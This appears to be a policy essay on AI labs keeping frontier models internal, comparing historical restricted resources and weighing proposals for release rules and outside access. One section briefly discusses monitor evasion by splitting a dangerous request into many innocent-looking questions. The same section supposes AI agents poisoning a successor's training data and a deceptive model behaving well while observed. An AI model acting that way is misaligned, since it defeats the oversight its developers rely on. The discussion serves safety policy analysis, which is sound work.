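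Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how far behind a firm can fall. If the best of them is six months behind the models that favored firms use, and G is 2, the disadvantage of a firm using it never exceeds 41%, however long the labs wait to release their own. Labs also can't withdraw a model that a company already has on its own computers. The limit holds only while open-weight developers keep up, which may get harder if internal models speed up the labs' research.

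Competition has already lowered prices a great deal. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports a 600-fold fall in the price of using language models, and finds that each major open-source release led companies with closed models to cut prices. Restricted models can be expensive by comparison. Glasswing's price for Mythos Preview was \$25 per million input tokens and \$125 per million output tokens, while Carbon's introductory prices were \$2 and \$10.

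The same paper measures concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and five equal companies score 2,000. The index for the market for running language models fell from 4,558 to 2,086, roughly the change from two equal companies to five. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, counts frontier models by developer and gets an index of only about 490 for 2025. When it counts them by country, the index rises to about 5,539 in 2026, because nearly all the developers are American or Chinese. A company with many suppliers could still lose many of them at once if one government restricted exports, as the US did with Fable 5 in June.

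These figures cover only models that labs have released, so we can't learn much about withholding from them. The market could look more competitive every year while the best models stayed inside the labs. Competition also appears to be weaker among the leading labs. In late 2024, Korinek and Vipra thought these labs were close to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut one another until prices barely cover costs. The 85% margin in Anthropic's stock market filing is hard to reconcile with that description today.

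*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* warns of a two-tier market in which basic models become very cheap but only the richest customers can afford the best ones. Whether that hurts the other customers depends on their work. A cheap model may be all that a small accounting firm needs to sort invoices, while a drug company may lose a patent race because its model is slightly worse.

### What happens to workers

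The best-known evidence that AI can reduce inequality between workers comes from a single company. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer support agents as their employer introduced a tool that suggested replies. Agents with the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least experienced and least skilled agents gained the most, while the best agents became slightly faster but gave slightly worse answers. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no tool. One likely reason is that the tool had learned from the best agents' conversations and passed on their methods.

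Giving everyone the same tool may narrow the gap between beginners and experts, but if only some firms have it, another gap may open between equally able workers at different firms. Suppose beginners at two firms resolve two problems an hour and experts resolve three. One firm gets a tool that makes its beginners 30% faster and doesn't help its experts. The experts' lead inside that firm falls from 50% to 15%, but its beginners are now 30% more productive than beginners at the other firm.

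Better models might also help experts more than the 2025 tool did. In October, Anthropic's public models could refute the assumption about shortest paths and 3SUM only after an expert gave them her unpublished notes. If this is common, the latest models will help experts most, and early access will also widen the gap between experts and beginners.

Higher productivity doesn't guarantee a beginner a job. An employer whose new staff learn faster may hire more of them, or may decide that it needs fewer people. Studies from 2026 give mixed evidence about which is happening:

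| Country | What the study found about young workers |
|---|---|
| United States (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen) | Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers |
| France (Banque de France) | Permanent hiring fell more in exposed occupations after late 2022, with no clear fall in total headcount |
| Canada (Statistics Canada) | No broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, which also fell in jobs with little exposure |

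The US and French results are consistent with employers replacing some entry-level work with AI. The Canadian result is a reason for caution, because a weak job market could reduce youth hiring in both exposed and unexposed jobs. Even in the US, the title of Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's study begins *No Widespread Displacement*. The studies measure different things, so they may disagree less than they seem to. For example, a firm can stop hiring graduates for permanent jobs and keep the same headcount if fewer existing staff leave.

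These studies group workers by occupation, and the customer support study compares workers who had an AI tool with workers who didn't. None of them compares workers at employers with the newest model to workers at employers with an older one, so any claim about how unequal access affects jobs is an inference.

Early access to a better model could move jobs from one firm to another. Suppose two equal firms employ 150 people each, and early access makes one of them 19% more productive. With a σ of 5 in the sales formula, its sales become twice its rival's. If total sales, wages and profit margins don't change, employment is proportional to sales, so that firm ends up with 200 workers and its rival with 100. People who can't easily change employers or cities may lose work even though the industry employs as many people as before.

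Autor and colleagues' findings suggest that the total could fall as well, since the firms that gained sales spent less of their revenue on workers. But the firm with the better model may also be the first to automate its own jobs, while workers at the firm that gets it later keep theirs a little longer. Unequal access could therefore hurt workers at either kind of firm, and we can't yet tell from the evidence which group is at greater risk.

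## Earlier cases of scarce technical resources held by a few

Economists can't yet measure how research changes when a lab opens its best AI model to everyone or keeps it inside. But governments and companies have restricted access to other technical resources that outsiders wanted, and most of those restrictions ended decades ago. We know something about who moved to get access and what ended the restrictions, and in several cases researchers have measured what happened afterward.

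### Supercomputers

In 1982 two American companies led the market for the world's most powerful computers, yet hardly any American university had one. A panel of fifteen scientists and engineers, chaired by the mathematician Peter Lax, studied the problem for the US government. Its *Report of the Panel on Large Scale Computing in Science and Engineering* (Lax, 1982) lists about forty of these machines in the US, including some on order. Eleven were for weapons research at the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia national laboratories, while universities had four.

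No American campus installed the CDC 7600, the most advanced scientific computer of the early 1970s, although researchers at several foreign universities could use one. This had more to do with money than secrecy. The National Science Foundation, a government agency that funds basic research, ended its program for university computing in 1972. Around the same time, IBM stopped giving universities generous discounts, under pressure from competitors and the Justice Department.

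The astrophysicist Larry Smarr described how the shortage affected scientists in "The Supercomputer Famine in American Universities", an appendix to the report. Scientists who wanted to simulate black holes or exploding stars first went to the weapons laboratories. Many took jobs there, partly because universities paid badly and had few openings. Others kept their university posts and consulted for the laboratories. Later, astrophysicists began going to the Max Planck Institute in Munich, which had a Cray-1 supercomputer for physics and astrophysics. Even employees of the weapons laboratories could often get more computer time for astrophysics in Munich than at home.

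Walsh reports in *From Famine to Feast in Supercomputing* that, starting in 1976, Smarr spent summers at Livermore, where the Cray finished in minutes a job that took all night on a smaller computer. In 1981 a colleague in Munich asked him why academics from the country that made supercomputers had to come to Germany to use one.

Smarr called his account anecdotal and limited to his own field, so we can't use it to estimate how many people moved. People also had other reasons to leave universities, as they do when they move to AI labs. The account is more useful on the drawbacks of temporary access. Visits lasted from a few days to a few months. Visitors often worked 100 hours a week with little time to think or read, and many left before they could look at their results. An evaluator who gets an AI model for a few days before release may have similar problems.

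Researchers in some fields had better access to supercomputers. The government began setting up a computing center for fusion research at Livermore in 1973, according to NERSC's *50 Years of Supercomputing for Science*, and scientists elsewhere later used it over a network. More than 900 people from 80 institutions used the machines at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in a single year. Lax's panel thought these centers proved that shared access could work nationally. Until that happened, a researcher's access depended heavily on whether their field had a sponsor with a supercomputer.

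More machines alone would not have given scientists enough access. The panel found that some supercomputers were underused even as leading scientists demanded time on them. A few commercial services sold computer time, but researchers lacked the money and fast networks to use them.

Kenneth Wilson, a panel member who had just won the Nobel Prize in Physics, thought many projects could start on much cheaper machines. In the statistical simulations he described, computing time rises with the square of the accuracy a researcher wants, so

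gain in accuracy = √(gain in speed)

Wilson estimated that a new Cray could be 40 times as fast as a cheap local processor but would give results only about six times as accurate in the same time. He wanted every theorist to have a cheap machine, with supercomputers reserved for a few projects that each needed a whole one. His arithmetic illustrates how a large lead in tools can produce a much smaller lead in results, though it doesn't apply directly to AI.

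A draft of Lax's report recommended keeping the supercomputers at national laboratories and giving academics access to them there. According to Walsh, Smarr called Lax in the fall of 1982 to argue for putting some supercomputers on campuses, and the final version allowed for that. Smarr then sent the NSF an unsolicited proposal for a center, and a research firm in California soon sent another. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that the NSF planned a competition for one center and asked Congress for \$20 million. The NSF eventually chose four universities and spent \$200 million. Time's *Matriculating at Supercomputer U* described plans to link their machines to about 30 other schools. Smarr ran the center at the University of Illinois and no longer had to go to Munich to use a supercomputer.

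It is harder to say how much science the centers added. In *Retrospective on the Lax Report*, written four decades later, Deelman, Dongarra and colleagues (2025) credit the US with broader access and better networks but still see gaps in training and scientific software. They assess how far the country followed the panel's advice. Estimating the centers' effect on research would require comparing universities or fields that got access with similar ones that did not.

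### Public-key cryptography

For most of history, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to agree on a secret key beforehand. Public-key cryptography removes that need. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encode a message, and keeps a second key that decodes it. Researchers at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, found the method first, and the agency kept it secret.

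*NY Times on history of public key crypto* (1997), a reposted newspaper report, describes the work of three GCHQ employees. James Ellis proposed the general idea, which he called "non-secret encryption". In 1973 Clifford Cocks found a practical version that was essentially the same as RSA, an algorithm later named after the three academics who published it. Williamson set out another version in an internal paper, *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (January 1974).

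Researchers at Stanford independently published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, and a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed with RSA. Ellis had already described the idea in a 1970 GCHQ report, and GCHQ had developed working methods two to four years before the public researchers did. It acknowledged this work only in December 1997, weeks after Ellis's death. *Going to war over prime numbers*, in Times Higher Education, reports that Whitfield Diffie, one of the Stanford researchers, accepted the claim of parallel invention.

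Few people can have joined GCHQ to get access to public-key cryptography, since outsiders didn't know the agency had it. AI labs, by contrast, announce what their internal models have achieved, so researchers know what they are missing.

GCHQ seems to have gained little from its lead. Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret* notes that GCHQ was reportedly hesitant to use the method because it wasn't sure the method was foolproof. Outside researchers might have helped settle that question if GCHQ had shared the method with them. The academics reinvented it and received the credit, while the original inventors waited more than twenty years for theirs.

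The dates show how long the secret lasted, but not how much sooner people would have had secure electronic communication if GCHQ had published. They also show that an idea is hard to keep exclusive when other people can find it without scarce equipment. Others may find a lab's training tricks in the same way. A model that takes a huge computing budget to train is easier to keep exclusive, even if everyone knows roughly how the lab made it.

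According to Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, Ellis was inspired by a wartime researcher at Bell Telephone Laboratories who had suggested that the receiver of a call could drown it out with noise so that an eavesdropper heard nothing useful.

### Bell Labs and its patents

Bell Labs was the research arm of the Bell System, the telephone monopoly that AT&T ran across most of the US. In 1949 the government sued to break up AT&T, accusing it of shutting competitors out of the telephone equipment market, partly by refusing to license patents. The Department of Defense, which relied on Bell's research, lobbied against the breakup.

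The two sides settled in January 1956 with a consent decree, an agreement that a court enforces. AT&T kept its equipment maker, Western Electric, but had to stay out of every business except telecommunications. It also had to license all its existing patents for free to almost anyone who asked. This opened up 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all US patents in force. More than half of the 7,820 were used mainly outside telecommunications.

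Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured the effect by counting how often later patents cited Bell's. Inventors still had to cite the Bell patents they built on, even when those patents were free to use. The researchers compared 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 patents from other owners that had the same publication year, technical field and number of citations before 1949. The two groups then received similar numbers of citations each year until 1954. Bell's patents began to receive more in 1955, when companies could already anticipate the settlement.

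Over about five years, other companies cited the Bell patents 17% more than the comparison predicted. The increase was 32% among young, small companies and individual inventors, but only about 6% among larger and older companies. This is probably because Bell had preferred to license its patents in exchange for licenses to other companies' patents, and start-ups had few to offer.

Follow-on invention did not rise in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. Bell's local telephone companies bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. Competitors could now use Bell's inventions but had almost nobody to sell to. Watzinger and colleagues (2020) reached the same conclusion in the published version of the study. The telephone equipment market opened up only after a second government lawsuit, begun in 1974, ended with the breakup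 of the Bell System in the 1980s.

Bell began licensing the transistor, Bell Labs' most important invention, on standard terms in 1952, hoping to avoid more trouble with the antitrust authorities. It invited more than 100 people from 40 companies to a nine-day course that included a visit to its factory. Thirty companies then paid \$25,000 each in advance for a license. Citations to patents by the transistor's inventors and their collaborators rose by 52%, starting in 1953, and did not jump again when the licenses became free in 1956. Predictable terms and good teaching may therefore have mattered more than the price. The size of the increase is less certain, because the transistor was so unusual that a fair comparison is hard to find.

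People also took knowledge with them when they left Bell Labs. Gordon Teal, who had improved the transistor, joined Texas Instruments in 1953, and William Shockley, one of its inventors, left to start a company in California. The rise in citations came from inventors with no link to Bell, which suggests that such departures did not cause it. Former employees and their collaborators cited Bell's patents less than expected. Watzinger and colleagues infer that people with links to Bell had better access before the decree, an advantage that shrank when the patents were opened.

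### Genes and mice

Two other studies measure what happened when outsiders gained access to a research tool that its owners had restricted. The one closest to a release lag concerns the race to sequence the human genome. The publicly funded Human Genome Project was already under way when the company Celera began its own effort in 1999. Celera published a draft in 2001 but restricted use of the genes that only it had sequenced. Academics could use the data for free in non-commercial research, but anyone who wanted to sell a product had to negotiate a license. The restrictions on each gene ended once the public project had sequenced it too, and by 2003 it had sequenced them all.

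Drug companies paid Celera between \$5 million and \$15 million a year for genome data, even though they knew it would soon be free. "They didn't want to wait for it," said Celera's founder, Craig Venter. Companies that compete on speed may pay just as readily to use an AI model a few months early.

In *Intellectual property rights and innovation* (2012), the economist Heidi Williams tracked 1,682 Celera genes until 2009. Researchers published an average of 1.2 papers on each of them, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in 2001. Companies and clinics offered diagnostic tests based on 3% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others. This comparison may exaggerate the harm, because the public project had sequenced some medically important genes first and left Celera with less promising ones.

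Williams therefore also followed the same genes over time. Researchers published more papers on a gene in the first year after it became free, and the rate stayed higher. She then compared genes that became free in 2002 with genes that became free in 2003. The two groups had looked equally promising beforehand. Researchers soon published at similar rates on both, but knowledge of the later group stayed about a year behind. She estimates that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%.

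A study of laboratory mice found an effect of similar size. DuPont controlled patents on two methods of genetically engineering mice. Researchers who wanted the mice had to buy costly licenses and report to the company every year, and DuPont claimed rights over what they later developed. In 1998 and 1999, the US National Institutes of Health reached agreements with DuPont that let academics get the mice by filling in a one-page form and paying a small fee.

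*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) examined citations to the papers that first described more than 2,000 engineered mice. The agreements covered about a tenth of the mice, and the comparison group was the rest, which were made by other methods. Williams reports that, in an early version of the study, citations to the papers on covered mice rose 20% to 40% relative to the others.

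Most of the extra citations came from researchers or institutions that had not cited that mouse before. The citing papers also used more keywords that nobody had yet linked to it, which suggests that the researchers were asking new questions. A scientist who might not pay a large fee to test a new idea may well fill in a form to do so. The American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016) adds that the agreements did not seem to discourage people from creating new mice with DuPont's methods.

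### What concentration achieved

Bell Labs is also the best argument for concentrating talent and resources. It employed 6,000 people in 1950, including four future Nobel laureates in physics. Besides the transistor, its researchers produced the solar cell and the mathematical theory of information. When Bell founded the laboratory in 1925, nobody knew which branches of science would help the telephone business, so the company paid for research in many of them. It was large enough to expect that it could use a discovery somewhere, while a small company would probably have lost most of the benefit to other firms.

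The weapons laboratories helped create the supercomputers that academics later wanted. Lax credits the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear weapons program, with starting large-scale computing in research and weapons design. The government also bought so many machines that it gave manufacturers a market universities could not have provided. The laboratories did some open science too, and Smarr worked with a Livermore physicist on simulations of black holes.

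We can't know what Bell's researchers would have done if they had been spread across twenty universities. Concentration also left many patents unused. In the 1930s, government investigators reported that Bell owned or controlled 9,255 patents and used fewer than half of them. The transistor spread quickly partly because Bell feared the antitrust authorities, so the US benefited from both a rich, concentrated laboratory and outside pressure to share its results.

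The genome race may also have done more good than harm, despite Celera's restrictions. Even a 30% loss of research on 1,682 genes would be like losing all research on about 500 average genes, less than 2% of the 27,882 in Williams's data. After Celera announced its plans, the public project moved its target date up from 2005 to 2003, and many observers credited Celera. If competition made the whole genome available even one year sooner, that could easily outweigh the lost research.

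A frontier lab could make a similar argument. If a period of exclusive use helps pay for a model the public later gets, outsiders may be better off than if the lab had never built it. The argument is much weaker if the lab never releases the model or anything as good. Celera's customers knew roughly when the restrictions would end, and Celera had no power to extend them.

### How AI models differ

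| Resource | Is it cheap to share? | Does it do research itself? | Is wider access dangerous? | Who else has it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers | No, users compete for time | No | Somewhat, as they help design weapons | Anyone who can pay |
| GCHQ's cryptography | Yes | No | Somewhat, as it hides enemies' messages too | Academics, from 1976 |
| Bell's patents | Yes | No | Hardly | A few large companies with licenses |
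| Celera's genes | Yes | No | Hardly | The public project, by 2003 |
| DuPont's mice | Fairly | No | Hardly | Nobody, but other methods exist |
| Internal AI models | Cheap to copy, costly to run | Increasingly | Possibly very | A few rival labs with similar models |

Bell could let a thousand companies use a patent without losing the use of it. An AI lab can copy a model almost as easily, but serving each user takes chips that the lab's own researchers also want. When chips are scarce, opening an internal model therefore resembles letting academics onto Livermore's Cray more than freeing a patent. The studies of patents, genes and mice leave out the cost of serving each user, which matters for AI. Paying customers can cover that cost, as they do for public models. Academics in 1982 often couldn't afford computer time, so the NSF had to pay for their access.

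The largest difference is that AI models can do some of the research. A Cray only solved the equations Smarr gave it, and Celera's database could not suggest a diagnostic test. Opening these resources helped largely because outsiders had ideas that the owner lacked. Williams makes this point about Celera, whose scientists did not know how to develop every product that others might make from its genes. A lab whose model can generate good ideas can pursue more of them itself, so keeping the model inside might prevent less research than Celera's restrictions did.

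That is only partly true so far. The public models that refuted the shortest-paths assumption in October needed an outsider's unpublished notes to do so. The case of the mice also suggests that newcomers bring different questions, and a lab might get less variety from thousands of copies of one model than from the same number of people.

A resource that does research can also help its owner build the next version. Engineers did this to a small extent in 1982, when they used supercomputers to design computer chips, but people did most of the work and progress took years. Knowledge about the genes that Celera held for an extra year stayed about a year behind, but an AI lab's lead could grow, because even a constant delay leaves outsiders further behind in capability as progress speeds up. We can't tell from these historical cases how large such a lead could become.

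Wider access to AI may also be more dangerous than wider access to these earlier resources. Nobody could do much harm with a mouse engineered for cancer research. Supercomputers are a better comparison, because the government provided universities with the same kind of machine it used to design nuclear weapons. But a capable model might help someone who doesn't know how to build a bomb in a way that a supercomputer couldn't. The studies also count later papers, patents and products without subtracting any harm from misuse. Even if a similar study of AI found a 30% rise in research, we still wouldn't know whether releasing the model was a good idea.

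The supercomputer centers offer a useful precedent for controlled access. Scientists could use the machines remotely, while the center's staff decided who got time and for which projects. A lab can similarly let approved researchers use a model on its computers, monitor what they do, and withdraw access. But a lab can't take back a model that people have downloaded, just as Bell could not take back a patent license that the decree had forced it to grant.

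Several rival labs have powerful models, which should make it harder for any one of them to stay far ahead. Rivalry helped make the genome freely available, but only because one of the rivals, the public project, published its results. Its rules required its laboratories to post each sequence online within 24 hours. A competing AI lab may match another lab's internal model, but it has the same reasons to keep its own model to itself. Developers of open-weight models are more like the public genome project, as long as they can keep up.

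### How far the measured effects apply

The percentages in these studies probably don't apply to AI, even roughly. Anyone could read a Bell patent, academics could look at Celera's data for free, and researchers could get some of DuPont's mice if they accepted its terms. Most outsiders can't use an internal AI model at all, which suggests that opening one could have a larger effect. But outsiders can usually buy a public model that may be only a few months behind, while a start-up in 1950 had no such close substitute for Bell's patents.

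The studies are more informative about who gains. Small companies responded most to Bell's patents, and newcomers accounted for most of the extra research on mice. If AI follows the same pattern, a lab that gives early access only to large companies and researchers it already knows will miss many of the people who would do the most with that access. The lab would also have trouble identifying them in advance, since many of the newcomers had never worked with the mice.

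The terms of access matter too. Academics did less research on Celera's genes even though they could use them for free, presumably in part because they would have had to negotiate with the company over any commercial discovery. An AI lab could similarly discourage research if it offered outsiders a model but kept the right to block their publications or claim a share of their inventions.

Bell's experience also suggests that opening a technology does little for the owner's competitors if the owner still controls access to customers. AI labs have less of this power than Bell did. A programmer can switch from Claude Code to a start-up's tool in an afternoon, while someone who wanted a different telephone in 1956 usually had to use the one Bell supplied.

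## Proposals to change the incentives

People who want outsiders to have better access to frontier AI are asking for pressure on the labs similar to that in earlier cases. A court opened Bell's patents to others, a public rival made Celera's gene data freely available, and a funding agency put supercomputers on campuses. Some people now want to tie a lab's own use of a model to its public release. Others want access for selected outsiders, public computing for researchers, or a requirement that labs disclose their internal models.

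### Waiting before using a model for research

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators embedded in the labs, a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of frontier AI as a whole.

Under the speed limit, a lab that trained a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could later make the wait much longer. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response from the AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland (2026) supports the idea but wants a longer period.

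Anthropic's own trial is much shorter. The company will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at improving future models, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Amodei calls this an experiment and may extend it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the difference between 14 days and 60 as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei wrote that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so a lab that waited 90 days alone might lose its lead, which is a good reason to want a law that binds every lab. OpenAI has also called for guardrails, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

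Eli Lifland projects that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He projects that a 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The two analyses agree partly because both use the AI Futures Project's model. The delays are modest because researchers keep working during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

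Labs could try to avoid the wait by improving their models in small steps. If the law covered any model that gained 5 points on some index, a lab that always improved its model by 4 points would never have to wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes to prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed its wait. A second 4-point step would put the model 8 points above that one, so the lab would have to wait.

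In annawang's design, the lab sends an auditor a hash, a short code computed from the model's exact weights (the numbers it learned in training). For a fixed period afterward, the lab may use that version only for safety testing. The period would start at 10 days and might later rise to 90. The auditor can allow early use in an emergency, such as when another model is already causing damage and the new one could counter it.

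The proposal lets the lab keep training the model during the wait, because Annawang worries that a ban would encourage labs to submit fewer versions for testing. But allowing training leaves a loophole. Models learn partly by practicing on tasks, so a lab could use real research problems as practice and keep the answers. To prevent this, the auditor would need to check the training tasks as well as the hash.

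Amodei's version also leaves most other uses of a new model unrestricted. A lab's mathematicians and product staff could use it on the first day. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding tool Codex, calling the model Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". Sottiaux said it let the team ship some of its plans about six months early. A rule that covers only research on future models would not protect customers who compete with a lab's products.

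### Making release a condition

Brinton would let labs use only publicly released models for their own research and development. Brinton doesn't think this would control the pace of AI by itself, but considers it a clear rule that would leave labs their revenue and let the US keep its lead over China. Patel would combine public release with Amodei's waiting period, so that no lab could use a model to build its successor until the first model had been available to the public for at least 90 days.

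The table compares the rules for a hypothetical model that finishes training on day 0 and reaches the public on day 105. That 105-day gap is about how long the public waited for Fable 5 after Anthropic's staff got an early version of Mythos.

| Rule | Lab may use the model to improve AI from | Lab's head start over the public |
|---|---|---|
| None | Day 0 | 105 days |
| Anthropic's 14-day trial | Day 14 | 91 days |
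| Amodei's proposal, 60 days | Day 60 | 45 days |
| Amodei's proposal, 90 days | Day 90 | 15 days |
| Brinton's rule | Day 105 | None |
| Patel's amendment | Day 195 | None, and the public is 90 days ahead |

Brinton's and Patel's rules would give a lab more reason to release a model. At present, a lab can use a model internally without selling it, so a lab that withholds a model loses only the benefits of release. Suppose a day of sales is worth \$20 million to the lab and a day of research with the new model is worth \$30 million. Under current rules, delaying release by a day costs the lab \$20 million. If the lab couldn't start its research until release, or until 90 days after release, the same delay would cost \$50 million.

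The rule would also create a new perverse incentive. Patel says labs should take the time to build safeguards, but his amendment would make that time more expensive, and a lab losing \$50 million a day has a strong reason to hurry its safety tests. Someone outside the lab would therefore have to set and enforce a minimum safety standard.

Amodei's other principles could help with this. Companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks each time they began training it or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed organizations would test it. A lab could no longer avoid checks by not planning to release a model. The government could block internal use as well as sales. Eli Lifland supports that power but expects disputes because the science of risk assessment is immature. Under a release-first rule, even an order blocking only sales would delay a lab's research, so a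 mistaken order would do more damage.

Public release also helps rivals. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an AI Futures Project post from mid-2026, says this is plausibly the biggest drawback of release, but that the benefits are probably larger. Patel suggests that public versions might refuse to help with frontier AI research, so that foreign competitors can't use them for that work while American companies wait.

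### Is a model that is too dangerous for the public safe for research?

Patel's defense of his amendment depends on his claim that every problem a lab must solve before releasing a model is also one it must solve before trusting that model to build its successor. He writes that if the lab's monitors can't catch the model helping someone make a bioweapon, the lab can't trust them to catch a group of AI agents poisoning the next model's training data.

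Whether that follows depends on why the monitors failed. If they couldn't interpret what the model was doing, they would probably fail inside the lab too. If a skilled outsider got past them by splitting a dangerous request into forty innocent-looking questions, the failure matters much less when the users are vetted staff.

Safe public use is also weak evidence that a model is safe to use in AI research. A classifier that blocks questions about dangerous viruses doesn't protect the next model's training data. AdamYedidia, whom Patel largely persuaded, doubts that an uneventful public release would show that a model is safe for recursive self-improvement. Customers can't give a model a chance to change its successor, so a deceptive model might behave well for 90 days. A release would be more likely to expose ordinary faults, because millions of people try things that a lab's testers don't.

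A weaker version of Patel's argument is easier to defend. As AdamYedidia puts it, a lab should take the lower-stakes risk with a model before the higher-stakes one. *Beware delaying public deployment* gives a reason to think the stakes are higher in research. A model that automates AI research helps determine the goals of its successor, and by the time that successor is ready for release, it may be too late to correct those goals. Delaying only the public release would not address this risk.

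The relative stakes could change with later models, though. The same post rates the risk of catastrophic misuse as quite low for models at the level of Mythos, but expects real trade-offs with later ones. It also notes that attackers probably have a bigger advantage in biology than in cybersecurity, and that refusing biology requests does less harm to defenders than refusing cybersecurity requests. For some future models, it might be safest to release them with their biology knowledge blocked. It is unclear how much a lab could block and still claim to have released the model.

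### Complying with a weaker model

Patel accepts some difference between the public and internal versions. In his example, Anthropic could use Mythos for AI research only if Fable were also public, even though Fable has restrictions that Mythos lacks. But a lab could exploit this allowance by releasing a version that refuses anything related to the lab's own business, costs \$5,000 per million tokens, or allows only ten questions a day. It could also sell a smaller model trained to imitate the internal one and call them the same family.

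A regulator could require the public version to score within 2 points of the internal one on an agreed index. That would catch a much weaker public version but miss most refusals and usage limits. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 already score about the same, yet the public can't buy Mythos. An auditor could also run the same real tasks on both versions and compare how many each completed. The rule could cap the price at some multiple of the lab's costs. But each added requirement would give the lab something else to dispute.

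A lab might also restrict a new model to a small team and call the work testing. A rule that counted from the day most employees could use the model, as METR's chart does, would leave out any earlier use. Fifty researchers might have had the model for two months by then, and they might be doing the most important work.

The refusals Patel would allow matter more than any of this to AI researchers outside the labs. These researchers would get a model that won't help with their research, and 90 days later the lab's staff would start using the full version for their own. Mathematicians and start-ups in other fields would gain much more from his amendment.

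### Access for chosen outsiders

*Model access for third-parties* argues for model access parity for people trying to make the future go well, including safety researchers, evaluators, forecasters, grantmakers and some academics. The list is deliberately broad, though the post says three to five organizations might account for most of the benefit. The proposal is narrower than public release because it leaves out the general public, rival labs and most of government.

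The main argument is that donors may soon be able to spend billions of dollars on AI labor for safety work, but the money buys much less if the best models aren't for sale. In the AI Futures projections for February 2029, lab staff have an uplift of 84, while outsiders using models three months old have an uplift of 9. A 20-person organization with the internal model could then do as much as about 187 people with the public one. The difference would be smaller for the many organizations on the list that don't do software research.

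Safety researchers at the labs have their own reason to want outside access. A commenter on the post points out that only one company can be in the lead, so most of these researchers will be outside the company with the most capable model when their work matters most. Even the leading company's safety staff could lose access if it restricted its best model to a small group.

The post's author doesn't expect parity to happen by default, and every way to achieve it looks fragile. Sympathetic employees can ask a lab to help an outside group, but managers can overrule them when chips run short or the security team objects. Employees are also less likely to help a group whose purpose is to show that their company is reckless. Donors could buy a data center and rent it only to a lab that shares its best models. That would give them bargaining power while computing is scarce, but it would be enormously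 expensive, and a government could still forbid the lab to share its models.

Publishing an access policy would require less of a lab. The lab could still change the policy, but people would notice. Publishing it might also encourage labs to share more in order to attract recruits. Amodei writes that when new hires tell the companies they rejected which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, those companies often become more interested in the practice. Researchers could likewise favor labs that treat outside researchers well.

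*Structured access* means researchers use a model on the lab's computers under controls such as identity checks, usage records and limits on topics. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program already take applications from organizations that do security work. A commenter under the post knew of no similar program for relaxing the limits on AI research.

The right controls depend on whether researchers want to study the model or use it for other research. Someone studying a model may need to fine-tune it or look at its internal calculations. Someone using it for other research needs high usage limits and permission to work on their own questions. METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards in order to evaluate it, which doesn't imply that METR could also use the model to speed up its other work.

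Every additional user is a security risk. If a lab with 1,000 researchers admits 200 outsiders whose accounts are equally secure, a thief has 20% more accounts to attack. Labs increasingly need systems that stay safe even if one of their own employees is malicious, and those systems may also reduce the risk of admitting outsiders.

The computing would be expensive. In August, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than \$600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, according to Liberty. That is \$150,000 over 250 working days, or \$150 million a year for 1,000 outsiders. Large donors could pay for that, but few university departments could afford \$150,000 a year for each member of their own staff.

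A lab choosing the recipients would tend to pick people it knows and doesn't fear, which would keep critics under pressure to stay friendly. An independent panel could allocate access instead, as the supercomputer centers did with computer time, and reserve some access for newcomers chosen by lottery. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a similar proposal from Anthropic for a system that would rate evaluators and assign them to companies, so that labs couldn't choose the most lenient one.

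Even a fair panel might weaken the pressure for public release. The people most likely to campaign for wider access are those who need it for their work and know what they are missing. Once a few hundred of them can use the internal model, they have less reason to campaign, and everyone else loses their help.

### A public research commons

Konwinski wants a public research commons, so that researchers don't have to join a company to do important work. It could offer shared computing and open models that no company could withdraw. Unlike the other proposals, it would require no action from the labs and would directly improve researchers' alternatives to working at one.

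Providing computing alone would remove only part of the incentive to move to a lab. In the earlier example, a researcher who moved from a university to a lab produced 30 more good results a year. A computing commons that matched the lab's chips would reduce that gain to 20, all of it from the lab's internal model.

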